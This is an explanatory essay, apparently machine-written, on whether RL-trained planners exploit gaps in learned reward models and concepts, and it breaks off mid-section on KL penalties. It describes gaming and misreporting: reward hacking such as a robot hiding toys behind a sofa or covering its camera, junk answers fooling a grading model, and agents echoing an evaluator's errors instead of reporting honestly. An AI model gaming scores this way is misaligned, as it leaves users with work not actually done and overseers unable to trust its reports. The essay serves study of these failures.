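# Whether planners trained by reinforcement exploit loopholes in the concepts they learned

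## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for the result, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used it to produce champion players of Go and poker, to control robots and to turn language models into assistants. People often want such a program to produce something they can name and recognise but could not write down as a formula, such as a tidy room or a correct answer. The score then comes from a second program, which has learned from examples to recognise what they want and is only roughly right. The question is what happens where the second program is wrong, especially when the program being trained can plan ahead.

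### Rewards, policies and plans

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat is the agent and the room is its environment. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The policy starts out random, and the temperature swings wildly. Many rounds of trial and error lead to a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F.

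A household robot that keeps a living room tidy fits the same scheme. Its states are camera images and arm positions, its actions are movements, and its policy is a neural network with millions of adjustable parameters. One thing is harder than for the thermostat, which is that the reward comes late. Moving a toy truck six inches towards the toy box earns nothing by itself. Algorithms therefore work with the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

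$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. For example, a living room with all the toys heaped in the middle of the carpet looks worse than it did ten minutes earlier, but its value may be high because the robot is nearly done. In practice the agent also has to learn its value function, and its estimate can be wrong.

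How does reward change a policy? The commonest family of methods, policy gradients, moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better that action turned out than the average. Suppose the robot makes four attempts at the same messy room, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other three earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm makes the movements of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less so.

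The update uses only behaviour that the policy has produced. The reward is a multiplier in the update, which has no term for the reason behind an action. A robot that boxes the truck to clear the floor therefore gets the same update as one that boxes it to raise its score.

A planner predicts the results of several courses of action and picks among them before acting. In model-based reinforcement learning, as Murphy describes it, the agent first learns how its environment responds to actions and which rewards follow, and it can then search ahead through that learned model. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a planner of this general kind for simulated robots. At every step it draws 256 candidate sequences of 20 actions each, simulates where each one leads from the current state, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight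 to those with higher totals, and executes the first action of that average. Lowering a setting called the temperature gives the top candidates more weight, which makes the planner search harder for predicted reward. Robots increasingly plan this way using rewards learned from human preferences. A planner can settle on a course of action that it has never tried and that no reward has ever reinforced, which a purely reactive policy is much less likely to do.

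### The room behind the sofa

No instrument measures tidiness the way a thermometer measures temperature. The usual remedy, in Lambert's account, is to replace the hand-written reward function with a reward model that learns from human judgements. For the robot, people might photograph several thousand living rooms from the doorway and label each picture tidy or untidy. Engineers would then train a network to predict the label and use its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the robot's reward. Another common method is to show people two items at a time, ask which is better, and fit scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. A reward model is one kind of scorer, meaning anything that assigns a number to outcomes or plans. Other scorers include value functions, test suites for computer code, and language models that grade answers.

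The target concept is what the designers want the robot to bring about, as they would judge it on reflection. The learned concept is the approximation of the target that the network picked up from the photographs. The two give the same verdict on most living rooms, but not on one where the robot has stuffed everything behind the sofa. That room looks the same as a tidy one in a picture taken from the doorway, so it gets the same score, and labelling more doorway pictures would not help. A gap, or loophole, is a set of cases like this, which are good under the learned concept but not under the target concept. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and could therefore end up hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

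A plan that exploits the gap can even score higher than one that does the task as intended. Suppose filling the toy box takes 17 steps, putting the toys behind the sofa takes 15, and finishing the room either way earns a single reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the box plan is worth $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.84, at the start, and the sofa plan is worth $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86. The designers added the discount to encourage the robot to finish sooner, but this small difference is enough for a planner that ranks plans by expected return to prefer the sofa.

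### Outside the agent, or inside it

The program that scores photographs is separate from the robot, so engineers can copy it, run it on any picture and compare its output with a person's opinion. Saying that the robot exploits this program means that the robot gets a high score from it while the room is a mess.

Suppose that training is over and the family has switched the judge off. The robot still tidies, and if it plans, it has to compare the imagined results of its plans by some internal standard. This may be the value function it learned alongside its policy, or a less orderly collection of features in the network that respond to bare carpet and full toy boxes. If a room with toys behind the sofa also meets this internal standard, the gap is in the robot's own learned concept of tidiness.

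Gaps of this kind are much harder to argue about, because exploiting takes two parties and here there seems to be only one. By the robot's own concept, putting toys behind the sofa is tidying, and doing it quickly is tidying well. It counts as using a loophole only when someone judges it by the family's concept. Two people can therefore agree about everything the robot does and will do next, and still disagree about whether it is exploiting anything.

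The same behaviour could also have different causes. The robot may have learned to pursue a clear floor, a goal that merely coincided with tidiness during training. Researchers call the competent pursuit of such a goal in new situations goal misgeneralisation. Or the robot may be a grader-optimiser, an agent that aims for a high evaluation rather than for what the evaluation is about.

The agent's concepts are also hard to inspect. If an agent has a separate value network, engineers can give that network cases and read its scores, much as they can with the photograph judge, but an ordinary policy network has no such output. Its concept of tidiness may consist of many partial influences on its behavior, each active in only some situations, and it is far from clear that such a concept has a highest-scoring plan for a search to find.

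### Three claims that need different evidence

Saying that AI systems "find loopholes" can mean that loopholes exist, that agents reach them, or that agents seek them. These meanings are easily confused, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

A scorer or a learned concept can have gaps whether or not any agent exploits them. Testing for gaps means collecting cases, checking how the concept rates them, and comparing those ratings with what people think on reflection. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports such an audit of language models that grade answers to mathematics problems against a reference solution. One of these judges accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of the 471 problems in the audit, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%, which is enough to show that it has gaps.

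A loophole can exist without a model learning to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues also trained a small language model with this judge as its only source of reward. Over 300 training steps, the model produced 76,800 answers, of which only five belonged to any of the fourteen kinds of junk under study, and it did not learn to exploit any loophole. The judge was still exploitable, because when the researchers first planted junk of these kinds in the model's fine-tuning data and then trained it on hard problems, it learned to exploit a loophole in every run against that judge.

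A planner reaches a gap when it ends up acting in it, for whatever reason. The relevant evidence is a score that holds steady or rises while an independent measure of the target concept gets worse. That measure must play no part in training or planning. In the living room, a person could walk round the sofa once a week and write down what is there. A better test for a planner is to keep the scorer fixed and change only how hard the planner searches. Bakshi and Bose did this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, using a scorer trained on 300 pairs of clips that one of them had labelled. The drawer opened in all 20 runs under the gentlest search, but in none of the 20 once the search was hard enough. When the true reward replaced the learned scorer, search did better than the policy it started from, which indicates that the scorer caused the failure, not search itself.

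Getting a high score in a way that does not satisfy the target concept is usually called reward hacking, or specification gaming. The term applies whenever a planner reaches a gap between the score and the concept, whether or not it intended to.

An agent seeks a gap when it chooses a plan because the plan scores well, whether or not it serves the target concept. The code shows that the planner in the drawer experiment chooses this way, because it weights each candidate only by its predicted score. A trained network has no such line of code to check. A language model that has learned to answer with an opening brace, for example, may only be repeating what earned reward before, without predicting the judge's verdict. An agent can also seek a gap without finding one, as when a robot aims for a high score but predicts too badly to discover the gap involving the sofa.

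An experiment on seeking must create a situation where the habit no longer earns a high score, and the agent must be able to work this out before any new reward arrives. Suppose the engineers move the judge's camera so that it now covers the space behind the sofa but not the space behind the curtains, and the robot can see where the camera points. A robot acting from reinforced habit will keep using the sofa, as will one whose concept of tidiness is just a clear floor. A robot that aims at the score will switch to the curtains immediately. If a robot switches only after several weeks of poor rewards, ordinary reinforcement explains the change, and the experiment provides little evidence about seeking.

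Moving a camera can't test for a gap in the agent's own concept, so the evidence would have to come from how the agent treats its own evaluations. Suppose the robot can foresee that putting a cloth over its lenses would give it a picture without clutter. An agent that pursues high evaluations has a reason to fetch the cloth, while one that pursues tidy rooms does not, as long as it evaluates the plan by the room it predicts rather than the picture it expects to see.

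Hardly anyone disputes that learned concepts have gaps. One side argues that a capable planner will end up choosing plans that fall in those gaps, because picking the best-scoring of very many plans favours plans whose scores are wrong, and that better planning makes this worse. The other side argues that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it without making the agent want reward. On this view, a robot that had come to care about tidy rooms would plan for tidy rooms, and would have no more reason than a person to look for ways to fool itself about them.

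## How a learned concept comes to differ from the one intended

The judge in the living room goes wrong because pictures taken from the doorway don't show the space behind the sofa. A second camera would fix that. But a learned concept can differ from the intended one even when every picture shows the whole room and every label is right, because people can label only a limited number of rooms, and more than one concept will fit those labels.

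### Many concepts fit the same examples

A concept can be treated as a rule that labels every possible room tidy or untidy. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a room completely, such as whether the carpet is clear and whether the toy box is full, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible rooms. If people label 5,000 of them, any labelling of the other 1,043,576 gives a rule that fits the training data perfectly. Most of these rules are so irregular that no network would learn them, but a few are as simple as the rule the family has in mind. If every tidy room in the data had a clear carpet and a full toy box, and every untidy room had neither, then "the carpet is clear" fits the labels as well as "the toys are in the box". The two rules give different labels to a room whose carpet is clear because the toys are behind the sofa.

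According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which rule the network learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from, and partly on inductive biases. These are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

One example is an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. The assistant describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It then looks for three weights that make the weighted sum highest for the flights Alice chose. Both times in its data, Alice took a non-stop night flight and turned down flights with one stop. Her real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three, and stops the most. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, because a dislike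 of stops is enough to explain them. An assistant that happens to learn these weights will prefer expensive flights and night flights, and when it has several non-stop flights to choose from, it can book the one Alice would like least.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the condition a formal definition, which they call goal-environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the objective used in training, $\tilde U$ some other objective, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of distributions of situations available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the two objectives if they have the same optimal policies throughout training:

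$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The other objective, $\tilde U$, diverges substantially from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. Suppose a training method may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal for $U$ on all of $\mathcal{S}$. The lemma is that if the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations. For the proof, consider an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the method may produce it. The agent does very badly by $U$ on some new distribution, since $\tilde U$ diverges substantially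 from $U$.

This proof shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. It assumes a training method that doesn't favour any agent over another that behaves equally well, whereas real methods have inductive biases that do favour some of them. Experiments are needed to find out how often those biases favour agents with the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, in which an agent learned to play CoinRun. In this platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, which a program generated so that the agent could not memorise a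 route. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

The researchers then moved the coin to a random spot that the character could reach. The agent got past obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Even so, it missed the coin less often than a policy unable to see it would. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by accident.

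Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the wrong goal, collecting keys, was a means to the right one, opening chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could not use half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it gives the agent more frequent chances to succeed than opening chests does.

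In another maze experiment, an agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither choice was obviously the correct way to generalise, but the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the rewards favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

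Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents, each with a different training history, to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some of the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

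The researchers measured an agent's learned preferences by putting it in mazes with two objects and giving it no further training. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had never required an agent to choose between two goals, so these counts might have shown no consistent preferences. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. They assumed that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one object over the other, using the same formula that engineers use to fit reward models to human comparisons. They fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to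 predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences among objects, many of which they had never encountered in training.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new one gained little. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore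 change the final preferences considerably. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

Their method of prediction, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list $\phi$ that marks which of ten colours and shapes it has. Its value to the simulated agent is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ records how readily agents learn each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. The simulated agent reaches its goal with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training then adjusts $w$ step by step to increase

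$$J = p + \tau\, h(p),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, and the constant $\tau$ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. In the absence of a distractor, each step moves $w$ in the direction

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

A second stage of training starts from the $w$ that the first stage left behind.

This formula explains the main findings. The factor $1-\tau v$ falls to zero as the goal's value approaches $1/\tau$, and learning stops there. An agent that already values red gives a red cross much of that value from the start, so it learns little about the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Old preferences persist because training on a new goal changes $w$ only along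 that goal's direction, $S^{\top}\phi$. Training on a red cross therefore does little to reduce the value of blue.

The researchers fitted a single set of 57 constants for all 298 agents and compared the full method with versions that left out part of the training history. The error in the table is how far the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) are from the observed ones. The last column again leaves out near-ties.

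| Basis of the prediction | Error | Preferred object predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | n/a |

The method also worked in a harder test, where its constants were fitted only to agents trained on one goal. It predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 from assuming equal chances. It could still improve, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices reduce the error on the full data to 0.092. The 87.7% figure also somewhat overstates how well the method works. It falls to 79.0% when the comparison leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object and covers only the rates for the two objects.

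An agent's earlier goals evidently matter a great deal. Their order has a clear effect in particular cases but matters little on average. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other systems, because Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run per training history. A bias measured in one set-up may also not hold in another. Brown and Young's agents relied on shape more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem chose by colour.

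### Running past the coin is not exploitation

The CoinRun agent had a wrong goal, but it did not exploit anything, because it lost reward by running past the coin. In the levels with a moved coin, touching the coin still earned 10 and reaching the end wall still earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. When the designers have specified the wrong reward, the agent's unwanted behaviour scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but, in goal misgeneralisation, is correct and compatible with several goals.

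If the score stays high while the true value falls, the agent has reached a gap. This test therefore also distinguishes exploitation from misgeneralisation. If both fall while the agent still acts competently, it has probably misgeneralised. If both fall because it is bumping into walls, it has lost its skill.

The same behaviour can change category. If the engineers add a camera behind the sofa and the robot keeps hiding toys there, it is no longer exploiting the judge, because its score falls to match the state of the room.

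In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then substituted a partner that took a wrong order. The agent kept following, collected one penalty after another and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than to pursue its score.

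### When a planner can use the mistake

The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An agent that reaches the wall without the coin has therefore failed by the game's reward, even though the critic's estimate is high.

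The actor did not use this gap, and its goal differed from the critic's. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The critic helps train the actor, but the actor doesn't use it to choose moves. A planner that ranked its plans by this critic would instead head for the wall and stay there, with no reason to turn aside for a coin.

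A misgeneralised goal becomes a gap that a planner can use when the planner compares its options by a score that contains the mistake. The flight assistant does this when it books whichever flight has the highest weighted sum. Suppose it can choose between a non-stop day flight with a cost of 4 and a non-stop night flight with a cost of 9. The flights score 4 and 11 by its learned weights, and −4 and −12 by Alice's, so it books the night flight. If we add another non-stop night flight with a cost of 15, which scores 17 by the learned weights and −18 by Alice's, the assistant switches to that one. The longer list has led it to a flight with a higher learned score and a lower score by Alice's weights. The assistant is seeking a gap in the sense that it picks flights for their score whether or not they suit Alice, although it does not detect that its score and her wishes differ. Its weights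 are wrong in a consistent direction, but scores with purely random errors also mislead a planner that searches through many options, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model can make the agent's behaviour worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

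A wrong goal can also lead an agent to the same mistakes the external scorer makes. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if all the training labels are right, they fit both the goal of saying whether the code is correct and the goal of saying what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent with the second goal calls that code correct, the engineer agrees, and the agent gets full marks for a false answer. The goal has misgeneralised but the score stays high, so by the test above the agent has reached a gap.

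Their theorems cover two cases. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that matches the evaluator rather than one that honestly reports what it believes. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every agent that is optimal for the training reward matches the evaluator, mistakes included. The cause in the second case is feedback that rewards wrong answers, rather than ambiguity. This result assumes full optimality, which real training only approaches. Predictable errors in the labels are still the more serious problem, because a perfectly honest agent would earn less reward than one that reproduces them.

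### What broader training fixes

If several concepts fit the training data, the natural remedy is to add cases that distinguish between them. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent ran past it much less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin only in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

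*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training never reaches a perfect optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, with $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce such an agent. In the paper's three maze games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept misgeneralising until the distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

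The same researchers tried choosing the levels deliberately. Their methods train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret exactly on the levels where that goal and the intended one disagree, so these levels become common in its training even if they were originally rare. The most capable version calculated the best possible return exactly, and it prevented misgeneralisation in all three games even when the goals disagreed on only one level in 100,000. In practice the best possible return has to be estimated. When it was, the same method did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests, where an agent seldom achieves a high return on which to base the estimate.

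Designers still have to supply the right kind of variety in training, and it isn't always obvious what that is. Shah and colleagues trained agents to gather apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were around almost all the time, so collecting shields was a good habit. In episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they gathered fewer apples than they could have. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. The agents had created the new situation through their own success, which the designers of a more complicated task might easily fail to foresee. Other conditions stay constant throughout training because nobody thinks to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant from before the Covid pandemic that learned to book restaurants, when its user wanted to meet friends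 wherever she preferred. A planner that searches widely makes the problem harder, because it can find cases as unlike the training data as the images that engineers construct to maximise a classifier's output.

Broader training also relies on the reward being correct in the added cases, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption fails with the doorway judge, because if engineers trained the robot in a thousand more living rooms with different sofas, the judge would reward it for hiding the toys in every one. Choosing rooms by regret would not help either. A robot that hides the toys and gets full marks has no measured regret, so the method would not prioritize those rooms for further training.

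## Why searching over many plans selects errors in the score

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score is subject to the optimiser's curse even when the errors in its scores average out to zero, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its score is too high.

### The winning plan is usually overrated

The score of plan $i$ is $S_i = V_i + X_i$, where $V_i$ is its true value and $X_i$ is the error. Suppose the household robot compares ten plans that would all leave the room equally tidy, so that every $V_i$ is 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No plan is overrated on average, but the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54, so the plan with the top score is overrated by an average of 1.54. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and called the average difference between the top plan's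 score and its true value the expected disappointment. It is 0.56 for two plans and 0.85 for three, and it keeps growing, though more and more slowly, as the number of plans increases.

The result does not depend on normal errors or on equally good plans. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

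$$S_w - V_w \;\ge\; S_w - V_b \;\ge\; S_b - V_b.$$

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher score than $w$. If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more. The only assumption about the planner is that it picks the plan with the highest score, so the result holds whether or not the planner is trying to cheat.

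The effect is weaker when the plans differ a lot in value. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best plan gets the highest score 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Among plans of similar value, the winner also tends to be one that the scorer measures badly. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) illustrates this with ten bidders for an item equally valuable to all of them. One bidder knows its exact worth, and the other nine make random errors. The first bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens once in $2^9 = 512$ auctions. A plan that the robot's judge scores exactly would be just as unlikely to beat nine equally good plans with noisy scores.

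Errors in the score can be selected even when there is only one plan, if the planner adopts it only when it appears to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that does one unit of harm, measured with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero over all measurements but 1.53 over those that lead to acceptance, so accepted changes appear to do 0.53 units of good on average.

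### Small errors everywhere and large errors in a few places

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Let the true values of the available plans follow a standard normal distribution, and consider a noisy scorer whose errors are normal with standard deviation 0.5. Its scores have a variance of 1.25, of which true value contributes 1, or 80%. A plan with score $s$ therefore has an expected true value of $0.8s$. If $m_N$ is the average of the highest of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's true value and error average

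$$\mathbb{E}[V_w] = 0.8\sqrt{1.25}\,m_N \approx 0.89\,m_N, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_w] = 0.2\sqrt{1.25}\,m_N \approx 0.22\,m_N.$$

For 100 plans, $m_N$ is 2.51, so the winning plan has a true value of about 2.2 and its score is 0.56 too high. For 10,000 plans, $m_N$ is 3.85, so the true value is about 3.4 and the score is 0.86 too high. The longer search leads to a larger error in the winner's score, but it also finds a much better plan.

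A glitchy scorer is exactly right except that it gives 10 points too many to one plan in 1,000, chosen at random. A list of $N$ plans has no overrated plan with probability $0.999^N$, and the planner then gets the best plan on the list. Otherwise it almost certainly picks an overrated plan, since ordinary plans hardly ever score above 5. A lone overrated plan has an average true value of 0, and if there are several, the planner gets the best of them. For 1,000 plans, lists with no overrated plan contribute $0.368 \times 3.24 = 1.19$ to the average true value of the chosen plan, and lists with two or more contribute about 0.18, for a total of about 1.4.

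| Plans compared | Perfect scorer | Noisy scorer | Glitchy scorer | Glitchy scorer, overrated plans all worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | −3.0 |

The glitchy scorer is more accurate than the noisy one by the usual measures. Its average absolute error is 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the noisy scorer, and its scores correlate with true value at 0.95, compared with 0.89. An engineer who checked 100 random plans would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. But a planner that compares 1,000 plans does far worse with the glitchy scorer, because rare large errors, rather than average accuracy, determine which plan it chooses.

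The glitchy scorer's results improve again when the planner searches more than 10,000 plans. By then many plans are overrated, and the planner picks the best of them, as if it were searching a list a thousand times shorter. It needs more than 50,000 plans to get back to the true value it had with 100. This recovery depends on the overrated plans being as good on average as the others. That assumption is optimistic, since putting toys behind the sofa is overrated because it is bad. In the last column of the table, where every overrated plan has a true value of −3 and a score of 7, the planner never recovers.

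Testing the scorer on fresh data does not necessarily help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts an outcome from the strength of a treatment. The model is calibrated and accurate on average, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts keep separate data for evaluation. Yet the treatment that the model rates best achieves nothing, and its predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. This happens because optimising selects a treatment strength for which there are few data, and the model is much less accurate there.

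Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as evidence, combining it with prior expectations, and choosing by the resulting estimate. For the noisy scorer, this multiplies every score by 0.8, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. For the glitchy scorer, it subtracts 10 from any score above about 5, which makes the choice almost perfect. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. Designers who knew that scores above 5 were 10 points too high would have repaired the scorer.

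### Four Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen when someone optimises a measure instead of a goal.

In the regressional effect, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise, as with the noisy scorer. Every inexact measure has this effect, but when the errors are normally distributed, it only makes the gains smaller than they look.

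The extremal effect occurs when plans with extreme scores are unlike the plans on which the relationship between score and goal was observed. Sometimes the learned relationship was a simplification that worked well enough within the observed range, as the flight assistant's weights did. Sometimes the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as with the glitchy scorer, whose score equals the true value up to about 5 and is 10 too high above that. One could also call these glitches an odd kind of noise, so the boundary between the two effects is not sharp.

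The causal effect arises when a planner acts on something that normally accompanies the goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Hiding toys behind the sofa is another example. In the training photographs the carpet was clear because someone had tidied, but the robot can clear the carpet without tidying.

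The adversarial effect requires a second agent that has its own goal and exploits its knowledge of the measure. The robot behind the sofa is an example only if it counts as an agent that wants the score for itself, rather than as the family's instrument. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might no longer hold once models could use such strategies. The noisy scorer and the glitchy scorer involve no adversary, so a planner can lose a great deal of value without one.

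### The tail of the error distribution

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Depending on the tail, optimising the measure too far may be useless for the goal (a weak Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (a strong one).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same question for the training of language models. Engineers usually start from a base policy $\pi_0$ and train a new policy $\pi$ to maximise

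$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $U = V + X$ is the score, $V$ the true value and $X$ the error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that move is penalized. Keeping the policy close to $\pi_0$ is meant to keep it among answers that the reward model scores correctly.

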